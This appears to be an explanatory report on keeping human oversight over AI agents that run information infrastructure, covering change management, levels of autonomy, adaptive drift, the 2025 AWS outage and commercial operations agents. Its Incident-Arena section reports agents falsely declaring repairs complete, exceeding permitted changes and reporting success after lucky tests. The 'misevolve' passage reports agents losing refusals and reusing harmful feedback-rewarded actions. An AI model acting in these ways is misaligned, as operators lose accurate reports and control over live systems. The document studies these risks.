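# Human Oversight of Autonomous and Adaptive AI in Information Infrastructure

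## Information infrastructure, the people who run it, and the argument about oversight

Information infrastructure is the set of shared networks, cloud services, databases, identity systems and software on which other organisations and services depend. A card payment in a shop, for example, uses the shop's internet connection, the payment company's servers, the bank's database of accounts, and an identity system that checks whether the terminal is allowed to request money. Opening a web page uses other parts, including the Domain Name System, which translates a name such as amazon.com into the numerical address of a machine. The people who run, change and repair these systems include system administrators, reliability engineers and database administrators. The word "operator" here covers all of them.

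Companies have started giving parts of the operators' work to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps using tools, such as commands on a live server. The worry is that this could leave nobody able to understand, correct or stop the infrastructure, and nobody clearly answerable when it fails. Judging that worry requires some understanding of what operators do and why their systems are hard to oversee even without AI.

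### Why infrastructure is hard to oversee

Hanseth and Lyytinen (2004), in *Theorizing about the Design of Information Infrastructures*, define an information infrastructure as "a shared, evolving, heterogeneous installed base of IT capabilities". The installed base is everything already in place, in which they include the users and their working habits as well as the machines. Unlike a payroll system, an infrastructure has no single purpose and no known group of users. The Internet would still be the Internet if all its present users were replaced. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of the networks through which firms in one industry exchange orders and invoices, and of the linked applications inside a large company. An operator who changes a shared component therefore often cannot list everyone the change will affect.

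Infrastructure also comes in layers. Hanseth and Lyytinen divide it into applications and the support beneath them, and divide the support into transport, which moves data, and services such as the Domain Name System. The same division applies again at each lower level. Different organisations often run different layers, and an operator can usually see only its own. In "function-as-a-service" computing, for example, a customer supplies code and a cloud provider decides where to run it. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* that the customer sees logs, running times, bills and quotas, but the evidence that would explain a fault may be in the provider's systems.

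Much of the equipment and software underlying information infrastructure is old, and engineers have to make new parts compatible with it even when they might not have chosen it themselves. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, call this the "inertia of the installed base" and give the example of optical fibres that run along old railway lines. Designers also have to allow for unlimited growth and for uses that nobody can yet foresee, which Hanseth and Lyytinen (2010), in *Design Theory for Dynamic Complexity in Information Infrastructures*, call the adaptability problem. Most information infrastructures have no overall plan, and no single person drew up the plans that do exist.

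Star and Ruhleder, working as ethnographers, spent three years visiting 25 laboratories and interviewed or observed more than 100 biologists for whom a team was building a shared computer system. They concluded that infrastructure is a relation between a technology and somebody's work. To a cook, the water supply is part of making dinner. To a plumber, it is the thing to be worked on, and to a city planner it is a variable in a complicated equation. Of the eight properties of infrastructure they list, the one especially relevant to oversight is that working infrastructure is normally invisible to its users and becomes visible when it breaks. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* reports that a bug in YouTube's distributed memory caching system took the site down worldwide for fifteen minutes in 2016. Few viewers probably knew the system existed. By the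 same reasoning, a cook would not notice that the city had lost most of its plumbers until a pipe burst, and the public is poorly placed to notice a decline in the number or skill of operators.

### What operators do

The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering, the company's name for the work of running systems, opens with the remark that "systems do not run themselves". Traditionally, system administrators assemble existing software components into a service, run it, and respond to events and updates as they occur. Much of this work is small changes and repairs, with an occasional emergency.

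Teams keep an engineer on call for emergencies. The engineer carries a phone or pager and must be able to start work on "production", the live systems that users depend on, within an agreed time. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, the limit is typically five minutes if the service deals directly with users or is very urgent for some other reason, and half an hour if it is less urgent. The same engineer also carries out or vets changes to production. A later chapter, Google's *On-Call*, describes the shift as diagnosing, mitigating, fixing or escalating incidents. It justifies having a human contact on the grounds that most of the company's reliability teams have not yet automated all their operational tasks. On that reasoning, the case for keeping a person on call weakens as the automation improves.

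Much of the work of running information infrastructure amounts to oversight, though it usually goes by other names. An operator who reviews a colleague's change can refuse it. Someone watching alerts can notice that a system is no longer doing what its owners want, and the on-call engineer has the access needed to correct it. Sign-off on a change, or on the end of an incident, records who made the decision. These routines are useful as oversight only if the people carrying them out have the knowledge, time and power to notice an error and change the outcome.

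### One change, from proposal to rollback

Zhao and colleagues sketch a faulty release of a payment service, which can be extended to show how an ordinary change proceeds from start to finish. Suppose an engineer proposes a new version that speeds up payments by keeping recently used data in a cache, a store in fast memory. The proposal states what will change and how to undo it. In the change review, another operator reads the new code and settings, asks what could go wrong, and approves the release or sends it back. Here the reviewer misses that the cache has no size limit.

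This is an ordinary mistake. Hilton (2017), a reliability engineer at Google, writes that some bugs surface only when the code runs in production, however good the testing, and that Google's reliability engineers now assume every new release may contain one. *Change Management*, a set of reader's notes on Google's book, reports that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages. It lists three defences: releasing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly and accurately, and reversing changes safely when problems arise.

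Once the new version is live, its memory slowly fills. The program begins to stall while it tries to reclaim space, and calls to the payment service slow down. The checkout service, which has had no reply, sends its requests again. The repeated requests add traffic, the traffic causes more delay, and before long the service misses its service-level objective, a numerical target such as a maximum delay for nearly all payments. An alert goes to the engineer on call. Zhao and colleagues separate several things that everyday speech tends to run together:

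| Term | Meaning | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A condition capable of producing incorrect behaviour | A cache with no size limit |
| Error | The incorrect internal state that results | Memory full of data that the service no longer needs |
| Failure | A departure of the delivered service from its specification | Payments slower than the specification allows |
| Symptom | An observable sign of the error | The alert |
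| Impact | The consequence for users or the business | Abandoned orders |
| Incident | A period in which the service misses an operational objective or credibly threatens to | From the first serious slowdown until payments meet their target again |

The engineer now has to work back from the symptom to the cause. Retries and queues sometimes make a component affected by the fault look worse than the one that contains it. Restarting the payment service empties the memory, and everything looks fine for a while, but the fault remains and the memory fills again. A rollback removes the cause by returning the system to its state before the change, though it cannot recover customers who went elsewhere. Even after the rollback, the incident continues until payments meet their target and the backlog of waiting requests has cleared.

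The harm from the release depends on its blast radius, meaning how much of a system and how many users one wrong action can affect. With traffic spread evenly, the fault would have directly affected about a twentieth of payments if the operators had first put the new version on one server in twenty, and all payments if they had put it on every server at once. The total effect is harder to calculate because retries spread the problem from the payment service to other services that nobody changed.

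### From generative model to AI agent

A generative model is a program that produces new text, code or images patterned on its training data. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a large network of simple processors that stores knowledge in the numerical strengths of the connections between them. Training adjusts those strengths until the outputs fit the examples. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and it writes by adding one predicted token after another. Its output is probabilistic, so the same request can produce different answers. An operator has no written rule to look up to learn why the model gave a particular answer. A language model by itself only produces text, but it becomes an AI agent when another program gives it a goal and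 a set of tools. When the model's output contains a command, the program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In the payment incident, an agent might start from the alert, request the memory readings, look up recent releases, and then issue the command for a rollback.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this repeated cycle separates an agent from a basic chatbot, which returns a single output to each query. Zhao and colleagues make a related distinction within operations, between copilots and operational agents. A copilot retrieves information or gives advice, and a human judges the advice and carries it out. An operational agent pursues a goal by alternately observing and using tools. They call a system agentic if it has at least two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, a lasting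 record of its investigation or hypotheses, repeated selection of what to observe or which tool to use, and a decision to stop, escalate or act based on new evidence.

By that definition, an agent may have no power to change a live system. Its authority, or what it is permitted to do, is separate from its capability. One company might let a model only read logs, while another lets the same model roll back releases. Agents also differ in their autonomy, which is how far they can choose and carry out actions without a human decision on each one. Some are also adaptive, meaning they can change their own later behaviour in response to what they encounter.

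### The argument in five premises

The argument about oversight draws on research into automation, professional work and service operations, as well as on industry claims. It has five premises.

1. AI agents take over operational work. SiliconANGLE's *From reactive operations to autonomous infrastructure* (2026), an article in the trade press, asserts that agents can already sort incoming alerts by urgency, piece together data from different systems and make some repairs by themselves, all "without constant oversight". The premise needs more than that such agents are on sale. It requires companies to hand them decisions that operators used to make.

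2. The people left to check the agents cannot do so effectively. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than a person can meaningfully review them, and that people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. What remains is nominal oversight: a human role that exists on paper or on screen, without the knowledge, time or power to change the outcome.

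3. Over time, fewer people have the skill to try. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a machine now does it, and Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to supervision itself: "oversight degrades the overseer". A shortage could also come from newcomers who never acquire the skill. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*, note that professions typically train people by apprenticeship, through performing and mastering key tasks, and that generative tools can automate such tasks. Their subject is professions such as law and accountancy, so the application to operators is an extension.

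4. Errors then reach live systems and spread. Zhao and colleagues describe modern services as having long paths along which a failure can travel, and they count an agent's own actions as one more way for a failure to start. The payment example involved one bad release and a few automatic retries. An agent with wide permissions could take many such actions before anyone looked.

5. Nobody is clearly answerable, so little pressure corrects any of this. An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no person or organisation can properly be made to answer for it. Jarzębowicz and colleagues, who reviewed 28 literature reviews and research agendas on generative AI, report that no clear framework assigns responsibility when such a system causes harm. They also describe suppliers who refuse to guarantee how their models will perform, which leaves the adopting company with the risk. (That is a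 different situation from one in which nobody carries the risk.)

The conclusion is that information infrastructure could come to lack people who can understand, correct or stop it, with nobody clearly responsible for its failures. The first three premises explain the shortage of capable people, and the fourth explains why it matters to everyone who depends on the systems. The fifth explains why the situation might persist, even though one would normally expect a company that suffers from bad oversight to improve it.

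Each premise could fail independently, and each failure would weaken the conclusion differently. Companies might confine agents to giving advice, in which case operators would still make every change and most of the remaining argument would not apply. Reviewers might check agents well if they had enough time and information, even where agents did most of the work. Regular practice might preserve operators' skills. Gradual releases and quick rollbacks might contain most errors, so that weak oversight would do less harm than the argument assumes, although few people would still be able to step in. Laws or contracts might also settle who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and a company that expects to pay for failures has a reason to keep its reviewers competent and its operators in practice.

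## What makes a system autonomous or adaptive

The word "autonomous" often covers three different properties: automation, autonomy and adaptation. Long before generative models existed, operators ran programs unattended, such as a script that deletes old log files every night, without fear of losing control of them. An AI agent may also run unattended, so some other property must make it harder to oversee.

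An automated system follows a rule that someone set in advance. An autonomous system chooses its own actions, and an adaptive one changes its later behaviour in response to what it encounters. Each property can occur without the others. A program that deletes log files by a fixed rule is only automated. An agent that investigates outages and chooses between a restart and a rollback, but runs the same model each time and keeps no record, is autonomous without being adaptive, because past incidents do not affect how it handles later ones. A program that ranks the likely causes of an alert, and moves a cause up the list whenever engineers confirm it, is adaptive without being autonomous, because it never acts on the live system.

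*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers test agents, also treats autonomy and adaptation as separate dimensions. It notes that people use the word "agent" for systems that call tools, systems that pursue a goal over several steps, and systems that change over time, although each needs a different test. Operators have to work out who checks each action an autonomous system takes, and whether earlier checks are still valid after a system adapts.

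Engineers who study "self-adaptive systems" use "adaptive" more loosely, for any adjustment that one program makes to another while it runs. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a managed part, which serves users, and a managing part, which adjusts it. A system that adds servers under heavy load is adaptive in this looser sense, but it is adaptive in the narrower sense only if the managing part will itself respond differently next time.

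### IBM's autonomic computing programme

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed that computing systems should manage themselves according to goals set by their administrators. He called the idea autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. He proposed it partly because the need for operators was growing. Ganek and Corbi (2003) observed in IBM's own journal that increasingly complex systems "require more and more skilled IT professionals" to install, run and maintain them.

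*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes systems that would configure themselves, tune their own performance, repair their own faults and defend themselves against attack. In one of its examples, an accounting system installs an upgrade made of five modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system returns to the old version, uses its logs to identify the module containing the bug, and sends a report to a human developer, who corrects the code.

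The design behind this is a loop. A program called the autonomic manager watches over a managed element, such as a database, in four steps:

1. Monitoring collects measurements, such as the response time of a payment service.
2. Analysis works out whether anything needs to change, for instance by comparing the response time with its target.
3. Planning selects the actions, such as adding two servers.
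4. Execution carries them out, after which monitoring shows whether they helped.

All four steps draw on shared knowledge, which for the payment service would include the target, the number of servers running and the maximum allowed. Engineers call this arrangement MAPE-K for short.

Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Automated functions would at first only collect information, then advise, and later make lower-level decisions as trust in them grew, leaving people with fewer and more general decisions. They warned that self-management would "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake people made in specifying goals, and that such mistakes would be hard to trace. For example, if an operator tells the software managing a payment service to minimise the average time of completed payments but forgets to mention failed ones, the software could satisfy the goal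 by rejecting every slow payment.

### When a generative model does the analysis and planning

In older self-adaptive systems, people often wrote the possible plans in advance. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that frameworks such as Rainbow choose among ready-made strategies at run time, and that engineers can examine those strategies with probabilistic model checking, which uses a mathematical model of a system to calculate how probable an outcome is. A reviewer can read the whole list of strategies, though it may be incomplete.

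A generative model removes that limit. Li and colleagues describe how it can be used throughout the loop to turn free-text logs into structured data, plan from documentation written in ordinary language, and analyse a failed attempt before trying something else. The system can therefore respond to a fault that nobody listed, but people can't read through its possible responses beforehand.

The payment service with the unlimited cache shows the difference. Suppose a scaling rule adds a server whenever the average response time exceeds 750 milliseconds, up to a maximum of six servers. The service has two servers when its response time reaches 900 milliseconds, so the rule adds a third. Payments speed up because each server now handles fewer of them. But every server runs the faulty release, so its memory keeps filling, though more slowly. The rule adds three more servers and then can do nothing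 more. An operator who had read the rule could have predicted every step, including the rule's failure to fix the fault.

Now suppose an agent receives the same alert, with instructions to bring the response time below 750 milliseconds without losing payments or exceeding six servers. It checks the memory readings, finds that memory use began to rise after the latest release, and compares adding servers, restarting and rolling back the release. It chooses the rollback, which removes the cause. This response is better than the rule's but less predictable, because on another day the same model might choose a restart, and the slowdown would return. A company that approves the agent is therefore approving a goal, a set of tools and some limits, rather than a known action as it would with the rule.

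The two can work together. The figures of 900 and 750 milliseconds come from *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which keeps a fixed rule for emergencies. At 900 milliseconds the rule turns down a "dimmer", lowering the quality of responses to reduce the workload. Once the service is stable, a language model looks up records of the spike, proposes adding a server and tests the proposal on a predictive model. A separate verifier rejects any plan that breaks a stated limit, such as a maximum of three servers. Another component uses the history of these decisions to revise the policies, which makes the system adaptive as well as autonomous. In preliminary tests on two standard research systems, POLARIS outperformed existing methods, and on one of them it cut the median response time by 27.3%. Those tests are weak evidence of how well the verifier would protect a live payment service,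 because it can enforce only the limits that people have thought to specify.

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* describes a more cautious design. A language model writes a list of rules, and the managing program reuses the list only where probabilistic model checking verifies it. The live system then follows fixed rules again. This restores much of the predictability lost by using a language model, provided that the mathematical model used for checking resembles the real service.

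### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and machines has ten levels. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) adopted it from earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to object before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

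An approval gate, a point at which an agent must wait for a human decision, corresponds to level 5. If the operator is not paying attention, a level 6 system goes ahead, whereas a level 5 system waits.

Parasuraman and colleagues saw that one number could not describe a whole system. They applied the scale separately to four functions that closely resemble the steps of IBM's loop. For the payment service, the division might look like this:

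| Function | Scaling rule | Agent that only advises | Agent that may act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads the response time | Selects logs and measurements to read | Selects logs and measurements to read |
| Analysing it | Compares one number with a limit | Proposes a cause | Proposes a cause |
| Deciding | Always adds a server | Recommends a remedy, and the engineer decides | Chooses a remedy |
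| Acting | Starts the server | Leaves the action to the engineer | Carries out the remedy |

The scaling rule needs no human at any step, but its analysis is trivial. The advisory agent does difficult analysis but makes no changes. Calling either system "highly automated" would be accurate about one part of it and misleading about the rest.

A later scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Here, "operator" means whoever directs the agent, not necessarily someone who runs infrastructure. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly uses separate scales for what an agent can do and what its owner allows it to do.

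Even a separate level for each function leaves out the size of the possible harm and whether the system will behave the same way tomorrow. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, does include change over time, but averages it with everything else. The proposed index is

$$AIx = \frac{D+E+R+M}{4}$$

where D is independence in deciding, E is autonomy in carrying out actions, R is responsiveness to events and M is the capacity for self-modification, each between 0 and 1. A system that acts entirely alone but never alters itself could score 1, 1, 1 and 0. One that leaves half its decisions and actions to people but freely modifies itself could score 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Both have an index of 0.75. An operator would want to watch the actions of one and the modifications of the other.

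### Why yesterday's approval may not cover today's behaviour

Suppose a company tests the payment agent on Monday and approves it. By Friday the agent may behave differently for any of four reasons.

An adaptive system may change its own settings after it has been tested. Kephart and Chess noted that a large database can have hundreds of adjustable parameters, and that tuning one subsystem can have unexpected effects on the whole. A self-tuning agent might learn that brief slowdowns usually pass and raise its alarm limit from 750 to 1,100 milliseconds, when earlier tests covered only the old value. This is the easiest kind of change to approve in advance, because a company can test a range of values and forbid the rest. Approved ranges offer less assurance when several programs tune themselves at once. Kephart and Chess warned that programs adapting to one another may never settle. Each could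 stay within its own approved range while together they made the service unstable.

The agent may also have accumulated memories or instructions. After a restart that happened to help, it might save a note that restarts fix slow payments. When a bank's slow computer later causes a similar delay, the agent finds the note and restarts a healthy service, interrupting payments in progress. A reviewer who compared the model and the program with Monday's versions would find no changes.

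*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures an effect of this sort. A coding agent worked through three rounds of software repair tasks and saved the strategies it had found useful. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before the tasks, but only 54.4% when given the saved strategies, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had retrained the model or planted anything in its memory. In another experiment, the researchers gave seven models invented work histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models took actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the people they were supposed to serve. Because the researchers wrote those histories by hand, the figure shows that the effect occurs, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Neither experiment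 involved running infrastructure.

A system may go further and rewrite its code. *Toward architecting self-coding information systems* (Falcão, Elberzhager and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) defines a self-coding information system as one that generates source code for at least one of its own subsystems and uses that code at run time. The paper cites an experiment in which a system received data in an unfamiliar format, had a language model write a converter, and then compiled, deployed, tested and used it on the spot. Ordinary change control would recognise the converter as new code that needs a review, but the system puts it to use without one. The company therefore ends up running a program it has never seen, even though it approved the system that produced it.

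Shao and colleagues found that agents which made and reused their own tools produced potential security weaknesses in over 76% of cases. That is a poor record for unreviewed code, although a good automatic test might catch many of them. In *The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering*, Gröpler, Klepke and colleagues (2025) expected that companies would eventually let AI deliver bug fixes and new features in well-understood areas without human-managed processes, though they called this "currently unthinkable".

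Finally, the vendor may replace the underlying model. This is not strictly adaptation, since the agent has not changed itself in response to anything, but the company faces the same problem. An agent usually reaches a vendor's model by name over the internet. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that, from May 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model. A customer could have received each version without changing its own software.

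A model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Smaller changes may matter just as much for an agent that issues commands. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists lower accuracy, refusals of requests that the model used to accept, and faulty output in formats that other programs must read, any of which could stop a rollback.

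Customers can protect themselves in part by requesting a dated version of a model instead of its general name. All nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way to keep using a fixed one. Even when the version is fixed, vendors can change the standing instructions, safety filters or routing around the model. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety evaluation.

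*Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that ordinary change control misses vendor releases because the customer does not make them. It proposes suspending the agent whenever a new version arrives and reinstating it only after new tests. This rule does not work for silent updates, because the customer has to know about a release to act on it. It also requires operators who can do the agent's work while it is suspended.

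### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lost its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls its most popular region. Most of its other services there also had problems, and the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the disruption to a defect in conventional software for managing Domain Name System (DNS) records and does not mention AI.

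Services such as DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which need frequent updating. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, and draws up plans for directing traffic to them. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

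That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had passed its check and was still working through its list when another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its own old one. The other Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by hand after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

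The Planner and Enactors form a complete loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. They would rank near the top of the ten-level scale for all four functions, since no person approved each update. They were not adaptive, because their rules had not changed in response to anything they processed. Whether they were autonomous depends on what counts as choosing. The Planner selected load balancers using a procedure that engineers had written, so automation seems the better description. The boundary is not sharp, however, and a complex enough fixed rule can surprise its owners as badly as an agent's choice can.

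The outage also shows that approvals can fail even when a system does not adapt. The defect had been in the software all along, and an unlucky sequence of delays exposed it. Because the rules were fixed, AWS could later reconstruct the sequence and identify the check that had gone out of date. Engineers investigating an agent might be unable to repeat its decision because the vendor had since replaced the model.

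The incident continued after AWS restored DynamoDB. The system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting computing power, had lost contact with many of them. Its attempts to reconnect took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines. Later that morning, automatic health checks began taking healthy load balancers out of service, and engineers switched off the automatic failover. Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the defect.

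Conventional automation can therefore cause the spreading failures described in the fourth premise of the oversight argument. A fair assessment of AI agents has to compare them with automation that already fails this way, rather than with careful people making each change by hand. Even before AI, people could not have approved every DNS update. They recognised that the automation had failed, turned parts of it off and improvised a recovery for which nobody had written instructions.

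## What AI agents can do in operations and what they are allowed to do

The first premise of the oversight argument is that AI agents are taking over operators' decisions. Whether this is true depends on how good agents are at the work and how much of it companies let them do.

### Authority and evidence in published systems

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems built on language models and recorded three things about each. Capability is the part of an incident that the system handles, such as finding the cause or choosing a repair. Authority is the most that the system did in tests without a new human decision, whatever its designers hoped it might do later. Evidence is how close those tests came to measuring an effect on a live service. The audit used these levels of authority:

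| Level | What the system does | What people still do | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: offline analytic | Scores or ranks data that someone supplies | Interpret the result and act | 0 |
| L1: copilot | Finds information, explains and recommends | Choose the evidence and carry out every action | 14 |
| L2: read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries | Approve the conclusions and make all changes | 6 |
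| L3: supervised operator | Prepares or carries out a specific approved action | Authorise each action | 0 |
| L4: bounded closed loop | Investigates and carries out reversible actions of a kind approved in advance | Set the limits and review exceptions | 2 |

In 20 of the 22 systems, then, people still made every change.

The grades of evidence run from E0, for an untested design, to E4. Suppose the payment company wants to show that its agent can deal with slow payments. It could reach E1 by planting faults in a test copy of the service and scoring the agent's answers, and E2 by running the agent on records of last year's incidents. E3 requires a user study or a real deployment, which shows that people use the agent but not whether payments recover faster. For E4, the company would have to let the agent act on part of the live service and measure recoveries and side effects against a comparison.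 Twelve of the 22 systems had some evidence at E3, but most of it concerned advice or investigation.

Nissist and STRATUS were the only two systems that could change anything. Nissist works from written troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps that its tools support and passes the rest to the on-call engineer. Its evidence is a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents. STRATUS separates the agents that read from the one that makes repairs, and it can undo a repair. It is designed to guarantee that repairs will not leave the system worse off, but the guarantee assumes that actions can be undone and that nothing else is changing the system at the same time. The reported tests used only benchmarks, which puts STRATUS at E1.

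The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found is for Narya, a system that predates AI agents. Narya predicts failures that would affect virtual machines, the software-defined servers that cloud companies rent out, and takes one of a small set of preventive actions. Its developers compared outcomes in production over fifteen months, which they could do safely because Narya could take so few actions.

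The audit probably lags behind practice. Thirteen of its 22 systems date from 2023 or 2024, and Zhao and colleagues excluded systems supported only by marketing claims. The audit includes neither of the agents that AWS and Microsoft now sell.

### What the commercial agents do without approval

AWS and Microsoft both made operations agents generally available in 2026. AWS (2026) released its DevOps Agent on 31 March. According to AWS, the agent starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives and compares measurements, code and recent releases to find the cause. It then writes a plan, which AWS says includes steps to repair the fault, check the repair and reverse it if necessary. AWS advises customers to give the agent read-only permissions so that it can investigate but not change or delete resources.

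The agent can now also make some changes, called directed actions. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a walkthrough from a Japanese cloud consultancy, explains that an operator must approve each one. Each approval covers one operation in one session, and AWS keeps a list of the operations that can qualify. Approving a change to one firewall rule does not let the agent delete a server. AWS has also added checks on new code before release, such as whether it would break existing alarms. These checks take over part of the change review that operators have traditionally done for one another.

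Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent has wider powers. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* states that the agent can run any command that a person could run in Azure's command-line tool, from restarting an application to granting someone access rights. Commands that only read information run immediately. By default, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*, the agent is in Review mode, where commands that change infrastructure must wait for approval. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* reserves that approval for administrators. The approval requirement is enforced only for the agent's operations on Azure infrastructure, not for its other actions.

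A customer can also switch to Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends this mode for systems outside production and for "trusted recurring tasks".

AWS's directed actions and Azure's Review mode both correspond to L3, the level at which Zhao and colleagues found no published system to audit. The research literature therefore has almost no evidence about the arrangement that vendors offer for changing live systems. Azure's Autonomous mode goes beyond L3, but it fits the definition of L4 only if the customer restricts the agent to reversible actions approved in advance. Microsoft leaves much of that restriction to the permissions each customer sets.

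Microsoft reports that it runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, and that they have mitigated more than 35,000 incidents and save over 20,000 hours of engineering time a month. If those figures are roughly right, agents have already taken over a good deal of work from engineers. But the figures do not separate repairs that an agent made by itself from repairs that an engineer approved, or made by hand after reading the agent's diagnosis. They also leave out failed and harmful repairs.

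According to AWS, customers who tried the agent before its release reported recovery times up to 75% shorter and a correct root cause in 94% of cases. One customer, Western Governors University, resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, but nobody handled the same disruption without the agent to test that estimate. All of this is E3 evidence, meaning that people use these products and like them.

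### Incident-Arena

AI agents perform less well in independent tests. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on 20 repair tasks in running applications. Thirteen tasks involved an office chat system modelled on Slack, six a business management program and one an online shop. Each trial started with a fresh copy of the application, simulated user traffic and one to three planted faults. The agent was given a short description of the problem, limited permissions and one hour to fix it.

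A repair had to pass two automatic checks. After the agent finished, the outcome gate sent fresh traffic for three minutes and required speed, errors and completed requests to stay within the range of a healthy system. The safety gate restarted the affected service, or triggered the fault again, to see whether the repair held. It also checked that the agent had changed only what the task allowed and had left protected data intact. In the payment incident, a restart might have passed the outcome gate, since payments would have been fast for a while. The safety gate should have rejected this fix, because the cache would still have had no size limit.

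The best result over the 3,000 trials was 64.3%, or 65% in the paper's own conclusion, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting. Averaged over all their settings, the models did worse:

| Model | Developer | Passed | Estimated chance of passing the same task three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54.0% | 34.5% |
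| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 44.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 39.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 37.3% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 35.7% | 14.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 30.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 28.0% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 26.3% | 9.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 25.6% | 9.0% |

The last column is more useful to a company considering leaving an agent unattended, because the same faults tend to recur. The order of the models is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks. The plausible range for GPT-6 Astra, for example, is 43% to 74%.

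Many failures came after the agent had found the right repair. Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with a usable record they carried out every step of the reference solution. Yet 41% of those 1,638 trials failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog of requests was still draining. In most of the others, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept making changes. Some agents corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

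When a task had several faults, agents often stopped after repairing only some of them. This happened in 595 trials. The agent reported that the repair was complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Fu and colleagues also grouped the failed trials by type of failure, and some trials count under more than one type. A planted fault or the damage from it remained in 809 trials. In 782 trials the repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger, and in 756 the agent stopped while the service was still outside its healthy range. The agent made a change that the task did not permit in 448 trials, and 317 trials failed because the agent ran out of time or steps. The paper gives two different totals for all failures, 1,948 and 1,861, so any percentages based on these counts are approximate.

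More reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly, from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest among the eight models with five reasoning settings, while the cost of a trial more than doubled. A small side experiment suggests why agents stop early. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that the database fault returned about once a second and no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported success after a test that happened to work just before the fault returned, and an operator who read only the report would have closed the incident.

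### Comparing agents with human administrators

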